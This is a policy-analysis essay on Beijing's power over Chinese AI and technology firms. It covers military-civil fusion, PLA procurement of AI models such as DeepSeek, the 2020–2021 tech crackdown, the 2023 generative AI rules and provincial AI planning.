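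Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2014 and 2015. He had inherited a defence industry dominated by slow state-owned conglomerates with protected monopolies. Some senior officers seem to have kept buying from these conglomerates out of habit or corruption, even when private companies may have had better products. Elsa Kania, who helped translate the 2017 AI plan, and Lorand Laskai, then a law student at Yale, described this history in CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021). They took Xi's attention to the policy as a sign that earlier reforms had stalled.

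In 2017 the Party created a central commission for military-civil fusion, headed by Xi. Provinces and some cities set up their own versions. The industry ministry has a department for the policy, and the state agency that regulates the defence industry issues its own plans. Within the armed forces, the Central Military Commission's planning, equipment and science departments each run an office or a fund for it. Kania described this arrangement to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission but could not tell how well these bodies coordinated (Kania 2023, in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*).

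Chinese officials now use the phrase "military-civil fusion" less often in public. McFaul and colleagues did not know why, but thought Beijing's goals for the defence industry had stayed the same. IGCC (2025), a University of California research institute, described a successor approach called "national strategic integration", which is meant to link the most important parts of the economy, the science system and the military.

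### How the army approaches companies

Procurement is the easiest channel to observe. In 2015 the PLA opened a website to advertise what it wanted to buy, so that companies without military connections could bid. Two years later it created a small unit in Shenzhen, probably modeled on the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, to find commercial technology and adapt it quickly. The Shenzhen unit has since opened branches in Dalian, Chongqing and Shaanxi, and its projects have included drone swarms.

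The army also runs competitions. Every year since 2016, it has invited companies and research institutes to enter unmanned ground vehicles in one called "Striding Across Obstacles". In Beijing's Zhongguancun technology district, an industry alliance of about 600 members introduces companies to defence buyers.

Some companies and universities share laboratories with defence institutions. Baidu had a joint laboratory with China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence conglomerate, that reportedly worked on AI for military command. Tianjin's government set up an AI centre that works with the PLA's Academy of Military Science. The academy has also recruited civilians for its AI and unmanned systems research, and in 2018 it agreed to run joint projects and training with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main civilian research body.

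Kania and Laskai counted more than 35 investment funds for military-civil fusion founded since 2015, with planned capital of over 68.5 billion US dollars. They warned that some funds did not spend what they had raised, and that others may have claimed more money than they had.

Almost all of this is steering, though the same contacts would also tell officers which companies had something worth demanding.

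### The claim that everything reaches the army

American officials often described the policy as though it had already removed the barriers between the civilian and military sectors. Vice President Mike Pence said that law and presidential order required all companies in China, including private and foreign ones, to "share their technologies with the Chinese military". In January 2020 Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, told Silicon Valley executives that Chinese companies and researchers had to do so "under penalty of law". The investor Peter Thiel claimed that a constitutional amendment required all research done in China to be shared with the PLA.

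If they were right, it would hardly matter which Chinese company an American firm worked with. General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, came close to that conclusion when he warned that Google's work in China at least indirectly benefited the Chinese military, even though its partners there were civilians. Pompeo called the risks to American security "enormous".

They relied mainly on the broad security laws that Christopher Ford also cited in his speech about Huawei, along with the Party's own statements about fusion. They could also point to real cases. In *A Sharper Approach to China’s Military-Civil Fusion Strategy Begins by Dispelling Myths*, a short article for the American news site Defense One, Kania and Laskai accepted that Chinese companies had several times acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military. These cases are a good reason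 to check a buyer carefully, but they fall far short of showing that every company does it.

### Kania and Laskai's rebuttal

Thiel had confused the Party's constitution with China's national constitution. In October 2017 the Party amended its own constitution, which binds only Party members, and left the national one unchanged. The new passage lists military-civil fusion as the last of seven strategies that members should carry out, after others such as rural revitalisation and sustainable development, and does not mention sharing research.

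Kania and Laskai found no other law that obliged companies to take part. The National People's Congress had put a law to promote military-civil fusion on its agenda in 2012, and a draft existed by 2018, but it had made little progress by 2020. Chinese experts complained that the policy lacked a proper legal basis. For instance, it was unclear who would own the intellectual property when a company and a defence institute worked together. Ownership would probably not have been in doubt if companies already had to hand over everything they had.

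Existing laws are a stronger objection to Kania and Laskai's argument. The National Defense Law of 1997 allows the state to punish anyone who refuses to perform "national defense obligations", a vague phrase that could cover a great deal. Kania and Laskai replied that the law had been in force for more than 20 years and had done little to get companies working with the army.

They also conceded the point that mattered most to Ford, that the party-state needs no law to make a company give up a particular technology. But they thought coercion was a poor way to equip an army. A modern weapons system can have tens of thousands of components from thousands of suppliers, and officials cannot threaten all those suppliers into working well together for years.

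Companies can also comply badly with government requests. When the Cyberspace Administration asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, Didi was reluctant at first and then supplied it on paper, which made it much harder to analyse than a digital file. Kania and Laskai also cited the dispute over Alibaba's and Tencent's loan data. Neither request came from the army, and Kania and Laskai did not think such cases made the companies independent.

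American politicians tended to treat military-civil fusion as a Chinese invention that gave China a decisive advantage, but many Chinese defence experts regarded the United States as the most "fused" country in the world. They studied how the Pentagon had worked with companies and universities on the internet, GPS and stealth aircraft. Kania and Laskai thought that American companies had been more open about seeking military work than Chinese ones. Amazon and Microsoft, for instance, were competing for a Pentagon cloud contract.

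Their most quoted figure is a 2019 estimate by Chinese experts that only 2% of private high-tech companies did any defence work, mostly in supporting roles. The estimate for 2010 was below 1%.

Companies with foreign investors, including investors from Hong Kong and Macau, could not get the licences they needed to take part fully in military-civil fusion. On paper this excluded Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, although officials could make exceptions. Qihoo 360, a cybersecurity company, left the New York Stock Exchange and relisted in China, apparently to show its loyalty. The foreign shareholders that Shou Chew cited in ByteDance's defence could therefore matter, because they made a company less acceptable to the army as a supplier.

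The 2% figure is less reassuring about AI, however, because it covers every kind of high-tech company, and the army does not need most of them. Even if the ten best AI companies all helped the army, the share would barely change. Kania and Laskai reported that some leading companies did have military ties. Besides Baidu's joint laboratory, Baidu and iFlytek had helped organise a military contest in machine reading, a technique the PLA wanted for intelligence work. Alibaba's cloud business had apparently supported data centres for military-civil fusion. Huawei had done research on 5G with a PLA university, and Kania and Laskai suspected its links went further than its executives admitted.

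### Did they understate the danger?

Two months later, Emily Weinstein of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) was more worried. In her *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2021), she agreed that military-civil fusion was far from complete. But she thought analysts should watch for progress rather than wait for completion, since a project of that size could not be finished quickly.

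She reported some progress. According to a Chinese state think tank, the number of private companies licensed for defence contracts had risen from just over 500 in 2013 to more than 2,300 by 2019. Even the higher figure undercounted private suppliers, because only some of them need a licence. Kania and Laskai had made the same point about an earlier count, so the two sides largely agreed on the facts.

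Her examples were drone companies. In 2019 the private company Ziyan exhibited armed drones that it said could fly in swarms and use AI to find and attack targets. The head of another company, Lingkong, told a Chinese magazine that defence firms had approached him about working together and that the policy had greatly helped his industry. Both companies presumably wanted the business, and neither example suggests that officials had to force them to cooperate.

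Weinstein also objected to comparing the two countries too closely. American universities invest in companies too, but MIT does not answer to Washington the way a Chinese university answers to the Party. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has long worked for the military, owned ten companies outright. In August 2020 the US government added one of them to its Entity List for acquiring, or trying to acquire, American goods in support of PLA programmes. An American laboratory dealing with that company might not have known that a defence university owned it.

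Weinstein differed most from Kania and Laskai, who wrote for CNAS, over what the United States should do. In their Defense One article, Kania and Laskai wanted it to reward Chinese companies that stayed away from the military, for example with easier access to American investments, because they thought foreign markets were worth more to these companies than army contracts. Weinstein thought that outside attempts to change incentives inside China had failed, and that Washington should focus on strengthening its own research and screening foreign partners. Rewards might influence companies that could choose whether to work with the military, but they would be pointless if the state could always override a company's interests.

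Other specialists thought the longer term mattered more. Zi Yang wrote in *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that Xi's government was fully committed to the policy and that it could eventually pose a substantial challenge to the United States and its allies. Kania sounded more concerned in April 2023 than she had two years earlier. She told the commission that the policy would probably outgrow comparable American efforts, and that the PLA had repeatedly modernised faster than outsiders expected. But she still thought that although officials could certainly force a company to transfer technology, this was "unlikely to be a systemic or scalable solution".

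### Counting the contracts

In October 2021, CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* tested these impressions against more than 66,000 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies had released in 2020. It found 343 contracts for AI equipment, held by 273 suppliers. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, also at CSET, later examined a larger set of AI contracts from 2023 and 2024.

| | CSET, records from 2020 | McFaul and colleagues, records from 2023–2024 |
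|---|---|---|
| AI-related contracts | 343 | 2,857 |
| Suppliers | 273 | 1,560, of which 338 won at least two contracts |
| Private suppliers | Most | Nearly three-quarters of the 338 |
| Age of private suppliers | Mostly founded after 2010 | Two-thirds founded after 2010 |
| Value | Probably over 1.6 billion US dollars a year (estimate) | 535.5 million US dollars in total, for the 2,090 contracts with a published price |

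These results are evidence against the older view that the army bought only from state-owned conglomerates. Private companies won 764 of the contracts that went to the 338 repeat suppliers, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. But eleven of the fifteen largest suppliers were still state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties, led by China Electronics Technology Group, the space company CASC and the arms maker Norinco.

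The typical private supplier did little business with the army, at least in public. The 250 or so private companies among the repeat suppliers averaged around three contracts each over two years. The average contract with a published price was worth about 256,000 dollars, which is useful income for a young company but negligible for Alibaba.

Companies also seem to have wanted the work. McFaul and colleagues counted 3,789 bidders, more than half of which never won a contract. The researchers suggested several incentives to bid, which would be unnecessary if companies were simply following orders: a supplier that does well on a public contract may be invited to bid on secret ones, profit margins can be higher than in the civilian market, and registered military suppliers qualify for subsidies.

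McFaul and colleagues counted companies as private, or "nontraditional vendors", if they reported no state ownership, but expected many of them to have indirect or hidden ties to the state. In the earlier study, CSET found that many suppliers had received equipment, staff, information or capital from the state, directly or indirectly. A private company may also have been founded to sell to the army, so a rise in the number of such companies would show that the defence industry was changing, but not that the army had gained any hold over Baidu.

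Both samples leave out secret contracts, which probably include the most sensitive work. McFaul and colleagues were also missing some records from January to April 2023, and they did not consider their sample representative of everything the army buys. They traced $535.5 million in spending over two years, or about $270 million a year, roughly a sixth of what CSET thought the army was probably spending on AI in 2020. The comparison gives some idea of how much is missing, though it is rough because the two studies used different methods. The army is unlikely to have cut its AI budget. The number of published AI contracts rose from 1,039 in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024.

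Procurement records also would not show compulsion, because an officer who could order a company to hand over its technology would have no reason to advertise for it. The records are good evidence that the army buys a lot of AI from willing sellers, but they don't show how often it gets AI in other ways. McFaul and colleagues were also unsure whether military-civil fusion had caused the growth in private suppliers. Private companies were making more of the AI worth buying, and the army might have turned to them anyway.

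### Buying, seizing and downloading

An army can get a company's AI by buying it, by forcing the company to hand it over, or by downloading something the company has published. Only a forced transfer shows that the state has power over the company, since a sale shows that the company wanted the money and a download need not involve the company at all. Even a forced transfer would show only that officials can make the company hand over a finished model, not that they directed the research that produced it.

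Many leading Chinese developers publish "open-weight" language models. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. Armies like this because they can use the model on a closed network, where the developer cannot see what they ask or cut them off.

The PLA was interested in Chinese companies' AI models before DeepSeek became famous. In October 2024 a military unit asked for Zhipu's GLM models to run on an office network, according to a US congressional investigation summarised in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). Interest grew quickly after DeepSeek's success in early 2025. Baptista and Potkin (2025) reported for Reuters, in *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms*, that the arms maker Norinco unveiled a DeepSeek-powered military vehicle that February that could drive itself at 50 kilometres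 an hour. Recorded Future (2025), an American security company, judged it very likely that the PLA had adopted DeepSeek's models early that year. It thought the army was probably using them for intelligence work, because a Chinese defence contractor claimed to have supplied a DeepSeek-based tool for that purpose.

Reuters saw a dozen army tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, according to The Jerusalem Post. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents over six months that asked for tools built on DeepSeek. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes another request, for a DeepSeek-enabled system to command groups of unmanned vehicles.

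By 2026 army buyers were naming several developers in their requests. In January a unit wanted servers for a command system that could run both Qwen and DeepSeek. In May another project asked for DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models on an internal network with no internet connection. A notice in July specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a practice network on which soldiers rehearse attacks. The army also wanted DeepSeek or Qwen to help doctors write medical records. These requests don't show whether the army got what it wanted or how well it worked. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examined thousands of such requests from 2023 and 2024 and found the PLA looking for AI in every domain of warfare, including systems to help commanders make decisions.

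Private companies won most of the contracts that Cheung and Lau found for DeepSeek-based tools, but these companies had not developed the model. One of the largest contracts went to 100 Trust, a company from Shanxi province that builds servers around Huawei's chips. The PLA could therefore buy a tool that 100 Trust sold willingly and that used a model DeepSeek had given away. Cheung and Lau thought military-civil fusion made it only a matter of time before the PLA used DeepSeek. They were probably right, but any army with suitable computers could have done the same without such a policy.

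Military researchers found faults in DeepSeek's models. Some at an army academy thought that its R1 model was too large for small unmanned craft and that another model sometimes gave unstable or overly aggressive tactical advice. Others worried that an enemy could study and manipulate a model whose workings were public. An army that directed DeepSeek's research could have asked for more suitable models. Perhaps China's army has done so in secret, but judging by the public discussion, it seems to be a customer adapting a product made for other people.

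The Chinese army's use of a company's models is weak evidence that it controls the company. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that Chinese military researchers had trained their own systems on the outputs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This does not imply that the PLA can give OpenAI orders.

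American officials have made stronger claims about direct help. In June 2025 an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence services and would probably continue to do so. The official gave no public proof, and even if the claim is true, willing support is not evidence that DeepSeek had no choice.

The congressional investigation took a wider view. In the foreword to House Homeland Security Committee (2026), published jointly with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the two chairmen wrote that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". They cited state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power, which were helping the developers survive heavy losses. They also noted that the State Council had called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". This gives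 officials ways to steer the companies and may be one reason so many of them publish their models, but it does not show that the army can tell them what to build.

The investigation's most suggestive finding was that people associated with a PLA unit thought to handle cyber espionage had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. According to IANS, the committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the unit and Zhipu, but did not say what was discussed. The visitors could have come to buy something, get help with a model they had already downloaded, or make a demand that Zhipu could not refuse.

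## What did the 2020–2021 crackdown show about Beijing's power?

Between November 2020 and the end of 2021, Chinese regulators stopped what would have been the world's largest stock market listing, fined Alibaba almost 2.8 billion US dollars and shut down most of the private tutoring industry. The companies barely resisted. The crackdown is the best evidence that Beijing could stop its technology firms from doing things. It is much weaker evidence that Beijing could direct them, because some of the same firms had been getting around regulators for years, and because the regulators seem to have done more damage than China's leaders wanted.

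### From Ant to the data laws

The campaign began with Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, which arranged consumer loans and left banks to put up much of the money. The central bank had been drafting stricter rules for such companies since 2018. Ant presented itself as a technology business rather than a financial one. It dropped "Financial" from its name in July 2020 and hurried towards a listing that valued it at about 320 billion dollars, more than JPMorgan was worth, as Angela Zhang, the Hong Kong law professor, told The Wire China.

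In late October 2020 Jack Ma criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Angela Zhang's *Agility Over Stability* (2022) describes what followed. On 31 October a committee under Vice Premier Liu He decided that all similar financial businesses should face the same regulation. On 2 November four regulators summoned Ma and published draft rules that would make online lenders fund at least 30% of the loans they made jointly with banks. Ant Group, Ma's financial technology company, had to call off its stock market listing about two days before its shares were due to start trading. In December the Politburo made it a priority to prevent the "excessive expansion of capital", and other agencies joined the crackdown.

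| Date | Action | Known cost or penalty |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Regulators halt Ant's listing | Loss of a record share sale |
| December 2020 to April 2021 | Antitrust case against Alibaba | Fine of almost 2.8 billion dollars |
| April to October 2021 | Antitrust case against Meituan, a food delivery company | Fine of about 0.5 billion dollars |
| June 2021 | The legislature passes the Data Security Law | New duties for companies that hold data |
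| July 2021 | The Cyberspace Administration investigates Didi | Fine of 1.2 billion dollars in 2022 |
| July 2021 | The government bans for-profit tutoring in core school subjects | Loss of most of the industry's business |
| November 2021 | The Personal Information Protection Law takes effect | New limits on using and sharing personal data |

The antitrust regulator fined Alibaba for making merchants choose between its shopping sites and those of its rivals. JD.com, a competitor, had complained about this in 2015, but the regulator took no visible action for five years. It then finished the case in four months, and Alibaba thanked it for the fine. Officials next summoned 34 technology companies and gave them a month to correct similar conduct. All of them promised to do so.

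Didi got into trouble for listing in New York after the Cyberspace Administration had advised it to wait and review its data security. Within six months it announced it would leave the New York exchange. The regulator also began requiring companies with large stores of data to pass a security review before listing abroad. ByteDance shelved its own listing plans after officials warned it about data security.

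### What the campaign cost

Zhang cites an estimate that Chinese technology companies lost more than $800 billion in market value in the six months after their peak in February 2021. The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, a 2024 interview with her, puts the eventual loss at more than $1 trillion. Investors became extremely nervous. In May 2021, Meituan's founder posted an ancient poem about an emperor who suppressed dissent, and the company lost $26 billion in market value over the next two days.

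A lower share price makes it harder for a company to raise money and to pay engineers in shares, but it does not close the company's laboratories. The crackdown's effect on new companies is easier to measure. In *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, Rong, Sokol and colleagues compared 41 industries in which the big platforms had been heavily involved with 127 in which they had not, from 2020 to 2022. After new antitrust guidelines for platforms took effect in February 2021, the number of monthly investments in the exposed industries fell by about 23% relative to the others, and the number of new firms by about 17%. Early-stage funding fell most. Investors became more cautious about the whole area, contrary to the common argument that restraining the biggest platforms makes room for start-ups.

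The guidelines came during a much larger campaign, so these figures probably reflect some of the alarm over Didi and the tutoring ban too. They are also relative, so if investors moved money from shopping apps into robotics, the gap between the two groups would widen even if total investment stayed the same.

The crackdown hurt start-ups close to the big platforms, but total investment in Chinese technology rose during its first year. Venture funding for Chinese start-ups reached a record 131 billion dollars in 2021, according to eMarketer's *China’s tech startups generated a record $131B in 2021*. Chinese chip companies received 8.8 billion dollars of venture money, compared with 1.3 billion for American ones.

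Nobody seems to have isolated the crackdown's effect on AI research. South China Morning Post's *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war* reported that China accounted for 51.7% of the world's AI patent filings in 2021. A Nikkei study described in KrASIA's *China trounces US in AI research output and quality* placed Tencent, Alibaba and Huawei among the ten companies producing the most AI research. Neither result is strong evidence about the crackdown's effect, because patents and papers often describe work that began years earlier. Any damage would have come later, for instance if the crackdown left Alibaba with less money for computing power in 2022.

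### Blanchette's puzzle

While the crackdown was still going on, Jude Blanchette, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, saw in it signs of both the limits and the extent of Beijing's power. In his introduction to Kennedy and Blanchette's essay collection *Chinese State Capitalism* (2021), he addressed the claim that China has no truly private companies. If firms were "mere appendages" of the Party, he wrote, Beijing would not have needed so many new data rules and antitrust fines to discipline them. Yet the Party had forced entire sectors into line with a few policy pronouncements, which suggested extraordinary power.

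The puzzle is easier to resolve if the power to stop a company is different from the power to direct it. Beijing needed a campaign because it had not been running Ant or Didi, and the campaign worked because Beijing could close them.

But the need for a campaign does not by itself prove that the companies were independent. Leaders also discipline subordinates they have the authority to command, particularly when they have trouble finding out what those subordinates are doing. Xi, for example, has run a long anti-corruption campaign against the Party's own officials. The firms' conduct before November 2020 is better evidence of their independence. Ant was designing its business to get around the central bank's rules, and Alibaba and Tencent were buying stakes in hundreds of start-ups with almost no scrutiny.

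### Did it prove that the Party was in control?

Many observers saw the crackdown as an assertion of the Party's authority over companies. The Economist saw a "systematic attack on tech by the party" meant to show powerful firms that they must defer to it. Johnson, in *The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector*, published by the Hoover Institution, argued that in mid-2021 Xi and the Party began a huge effort to restore their political authority across the economy.

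Zhang told The Wire China that it was "overly simplistic" to see the campaign as a deliberate assault on private business. The central bank had already dealt with the failure of Baoshang Bank, which was controlled by an opaque private conglomerate, and feared that Ant would be the next and much larger case. She thought regulators had strong, legitimate reasons to act against each of their targets. She may well be right about their motives, but stopping Ant's listing took the same power whether or not the listing was dangerous.

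Johnson and The Economist therefore had a strong case about Beijing's power to forbid. Ford had contrasted Chinese companies with American ones, which can fight their government in court, and that contrast held for antitrust cases too. In June 2021 a federal judge threw out suits that the US government and a group of states had brought against Facebook, whereas Zhang found that Chinese companies under investigation tended to be unusually cooperative.

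The companies also made concessions to the state that no law required. After its fine, Alibaba promised to spend billions of dollars on lower fees and better service for merchants. Tencent said it would put about 7.7 billion dollars into social and environmental projects, and Meituan's founder pledged shares worth 2.27 billion dollars. Officials had made fairly clear what kind of gesture they would welcome, but they do not seem to have demanded particular sums. This steering was backed by a threat, and officials could easily see and count the results.

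Regulators left much unchanged. In July 2021, the month of the Didi investigation, they let Tencent buy Sogou, China's second-largest search engine, without conditions. They fined companies for failing to report past mergers, but the law capped each fine at 500,000 yuan, and they did not undo the deals. In 2024 Zhang thought competition had hardly changed.

### Was Beijing moving money and talent into harder technology?

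Blanchette thought Beijing chose these targets because Xi was happy to see capital move from businesses like meal delivery to more strategic ones. "Xi doesn’t care whether people can have their meals delivered 14% faster", he told Goldman Sachs in an interview quoted by Fortune (2021). War on the Rocks, an American publication on security policy, similarly described regulators who felt that the companies' interests did not sufficiently match the Party's industrial policy or its goal of technological self-sufficiency.

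Officials said much the same in public. In December 2020, a commentary in the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, criticised technology companies for fighting over online grocery sales and urged them to aim higher. In March 2021, the premier listed semiconductors, operating systems, processors and cloud computing among the areas where China needed breakthroughs.

Regulators also treated companies in those areas more gently. MacroPolo (2021) called this "selective targeting" and gave Baidu as an example. By June 2021, 20 Chinese cities had signed contracts totalling 200 million yuan to use Baidu's self-driving technology, and its cloud business was growing quickly. Angela Zhang concluded in *High Wire* (2024) that the crackdown had steered investors from consumer businesses towards the technologies China needed to overtake the United States.

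It is hard to tell how much of the shift the campaign caused. By 2021 American sanctions on Huawei had given Chinese companies an urgent reason to buy Chinese chips, so chip start-ups would have attracted money anyway. Some of the companies' investments also predated the campaign. Zhang's 2022 article includes Alibaba's promise of 28 billion dollars for its cloud division in a wave of spending on advanced technology since the crackdown, but Alibaba made that promise in April 2020, six months before Ma's speech.

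There is even less evidence about talent. Rogier Creemers, who helped translate the 2017 AI plan, discussed new rules on recommendation algorithms in an article reproduced by CSET. He said the chance of making a lot of money at Alibaba or Tencent had "just been severely curtailed", which gave the best people less reason to stay. An engineer who left because of the rules might have joined a chip company, but could also have moved abroad or taken a quieter job.

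The choice of targets was also rather odd if the aim was to strengthen Chinese AI. Alibaba and Tencent paid for their AI laboratories with profits from shopping, advertising and games. A government that wanted them to do more research might have hesitated to reduce those profits.

This is decent evidence that Beijing could at least make one kind of business look risky and another look safe. Investors and founders still chose which chip company or robot to back.

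### Did rival regulators go too far?

Zhang explains in the most detail why the campaign was so harsh. Chinese regulators answer to the country's leaders, so they try hard not to contradict what those leaders seem to want. While Beijing was promoting the internet economy, an official who went after Alibaba risked looking disloyal, and complaints like JD.com's had no effect. Once the leaders had signalled a crackdown, an official who held back took the same risk. Courts rarely restrained the agencies and the companies did not resist, so little stopped officials from going too far.

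Agencies also saw a chance to expand their authority. In January 2021 the central bank proposed rules that would allow a dominant online payment company to be broken up. But the bank had no authority to enforce the antitrust law, and that law provided no basis for breaking up a company that abused its dominance. When the antitrust regulator fined Alibaba, it also sent the company 16 requests, on subjects including data protection and customer disputes. The industry ministry started its own six-month campaign in July. A little-known office of the Cyberspace Administration, created in 2020, became the gatekeeper for foreign listings. The antitrust bureau rose in rank in November 2021 and reportedly planned to grow from about 40 officials to 150.

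Zhang's account is consistent with the leaders having taken an active part. She cites a Wall Street Journal report that Xi personally stopped Ant's listing, and the Politburo set the direction. But the leaders apparently did not decide how far each agency would go, or how large the combined effect would be when all of them acted at once. Her account is therefore compatible with Johnson's claim about the Party's authority and Blanchette's claim about Xi's priorities. All three accounts equally support the view that Beijing could forbid what companies planned to do, but Zhang's suggests that it used this power clumsily. Beijing struggled for a year to coordinate its own regulators, and coordinating the research of a dozen AI companies would have been much harder.

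The campaign also made steering more difficult, because people are harder to persuade to invest when they know regulators can ruin them and doubt they will be warned first. Investors had learned that no court or company would resist a regulator, so any bad news from an agency could cause a sell-off. In December 2023 the video game regulator published draft rules, most of which industry lawyers had already seen. Zhang described their release as an isolated move by officials who wanted an accomplishment before the end of the year, but the market reacted so badly that other agencies became more cautious.

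### Why Beijing changed course

Singer and Sheehan, in their Carnegie history, divide Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four eras. In the "Go-Go Era", which lasted until early 2020, the government spent heavily and regulated little. The "Crackdown Era" followed and ran until late 2022. Officials then relaxed controls in the "Catch-Up Era", and since early 2025 China has been in a "Crossroads Era". Singer and Sheehan argue that China's leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and can afford the economic cost, and relax it when they feel behind.

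China's leaders had reason to feel strong in 2021. The economy grew 8.4% as it recovered from the first year of the pandemic. Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the Party believed China had caught up with the United States in important areas of AI.

That confidence disappeared in late 2022. In October the US government restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and in November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was far ahead of anything Chinese companies offered. Meanwhile the property market was in crisis, and people were protesting against pandemic lockdowns. Singer and Sheehan put economic growth for 2022 at 3.1%, one of the lowest rates in at least four decades. By June 2023, youth unemployment was 21.3%.

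The division into eras fits these events well, but it is based on only one full cycle. The economy and China's confidence in its technology rose and fell together, so nobody can tell from the dates which mattered more to the leaders. The crackdown probably also helped to end itself, because investors' loss of confidence was one of the economic problems that made Beijing want private companies to grow again.

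### The chatbot rules of 2023

The first big test of the new mood came in April 2023, when the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for generative AI, which produces text or images. Baidu had released its chatbot, Ernie, to invited users a month earlier. The regulator followed its habits from the crackdown and drafted a requirement that both training data and generated content be "true and accurate". Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, thought this might be impossible for any chatbot, since language models learn from enormous amounts of text and sometimes make things up.

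The final version came out in July and was much milder.

| Subject | April draft | July rules |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Companies must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies must take effective steps to improve it on these points |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Companies must take effective steps to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Unacceptable output | Retrain the system within three months to prevent a repeat | Retrain the system, with no fixed deadline |
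| Systems not open to the public | No clear exemption | Exempt |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan under the rules themselves | No separate fines; existing laws apply |
| Issued by | The Cyberspace Administration | The Cyberspace Administration and six other bodies |

The exemption mattered a great deal for research because it let companies train and test models, or use them internally, without going through the approval process for public chatbots. The softer wording on accuracy let them comply by making a reasonable effort.

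The scholars who objected to the draft had held roundtables and proposed specific amendments. Their efforts overlapped with lobbying by Baidu and other companies, because many Chinese academics advise regulators and work closely with technology firms. Zhang calls them "information intermediaries", who tell each side what the other is thinking. Firms had influenced AI rules in this way before. When officials were preparing to regulate deepfakes, Tencent popularised the more neutral term "deep synthesis", which ended up in the title of the 2022 regulation.

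Critics of the draft also had allies in the government. The economic planning commission, whose job is to promote growth, was the second signatory of the final rules, after the Cyberspace Administration. The order of signatures roughly reflects influence in the Chinese bureaucracy. Zhang saw the result as a victory for ministries that wanted growth over those that wanted regulation.

The companies' success was limited. Public chatbots still had to follow the Party's line, and developers still had to submit information about their systems to the regulator. Singer and Sheehan call the resulting system "highly burdensome", though clearer than the draft. The companies were also lobbying at a favorable time, when the leaders badly wanted a Chinese rival to ChatGPT. Similar lobbying would probably have failed in July 2021.

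Still, the episode fits poorly with the idea that Beijing commanded its AI companies. The regulator proposed a standard that the technology could not meet, and learned that it was unworkable partly from the people it was regulating. It could have banned chatbots, but that would have left China further behind. Within two weeks of the rules taking effect in August, 11 firms had approval for their products. Companies registered 64 generative AI services with the regulator in 2023 and 238 in 2024.

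### Courting the entrepreneurs

After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, China's leaders invited prominent AI founders to high-level Party meetings. Jack Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, were among the entrepreneurs who met Xi in Beijing that February. The crackdown had led Ma to give up control of Ant, and his return to favour did not restore it. But his return signalled to investors that the leadership wanted private companies to succeed.

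Officials also tightened control in other ways. The government of Zhejiang province, where DeepSeek is based, reportedly began screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders and told headhunters to stop approaching its staff. In March, regulators adopted rules that require companies to label AI-generated content. Singer and Sheehan thought Beijing faced an unfamiliar choice, because for the first time since 2017 its AI companies looked strong while the economy looked weak. Venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups was almost 50% lower in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, which gave the government a reason to be careful.

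Beijing has since begun another campaign against the big platforms, this time over price wars and other self-defeating competition. Officials have been testing it on hotel and restaurant services since October 2025, according to Caixin Global's *To save its economy, China must put an end to self-defeating competition* (2026). They have published a list of 49 practices that platforms must avoid, so companies have a clearer idea of what could get them punished than Didi had in 2021.

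## Could Beijing steer money and local governments toward its AI goals?

Beijing could very quickly get local officials and investors to put money into AI, and some of that money helped private companies grow. It had much less control over which provinces and firms took part, and it has struggled to stop them once there were too many. This is partly why there are now price wars that regulators are trying to end.

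### Provinces that planned first

Zeng went further than Ding in disputing the "monolithic" myth. He argued that the State Council's 2017 plan was closer to a slogan than a programme. In his view, Beijing kept it vague so that provinces, ministries and companies could fit their own interests into it.

Zeng's main evidence was the order of events. Ten provincial-level governments issued 11 AI plans in 2015, and seven issued nine more in 2016. In total, 14 of China's 31 provincial-level governments had published 20 AI plans before the national plan came out in July 2017. All 14 issued further plans afterwards, and many of these continued or modified the old ones, even though they made the provinces look as if they were following Beijing. Zeng calls this "old wine in a new bottle". By relabelling an existing scheme, a province could ask for Beijing's support for something it already meant to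 do.

However, the argument depends on a loose definition of an AI plan. Zeng traces the earliest ones to 2009, and his leading example is a plan for "intelligent manufacturing" that Guangdong announced in February 2016. Guangdong may have been responding to Made in China 2025, the plan for advanced manufacturing that Beijing published in 2015. So although the provinces moved before Beijing's AI plan of July 2017, they may have been following its earlier policies.

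Local officials had career reasons to support Beijing's AI goals. Their superiors judge them partly on economic growth, technological upgrading and support for national priorities, as Cheng and Lim explain, so an official who attracts a well-known AI company may win promotion. Provinces therefore offered the same companies similar packages of tax breaks, cheap rent and subsidies. In 2018 at least eight provinces and cities held AI conferences and competed to have Jack Ma, Robin Li and Ma Huateng on stage. A Chinese AI expert whom Zeng interviewed complained of "irrational competition driven by GDP targets".

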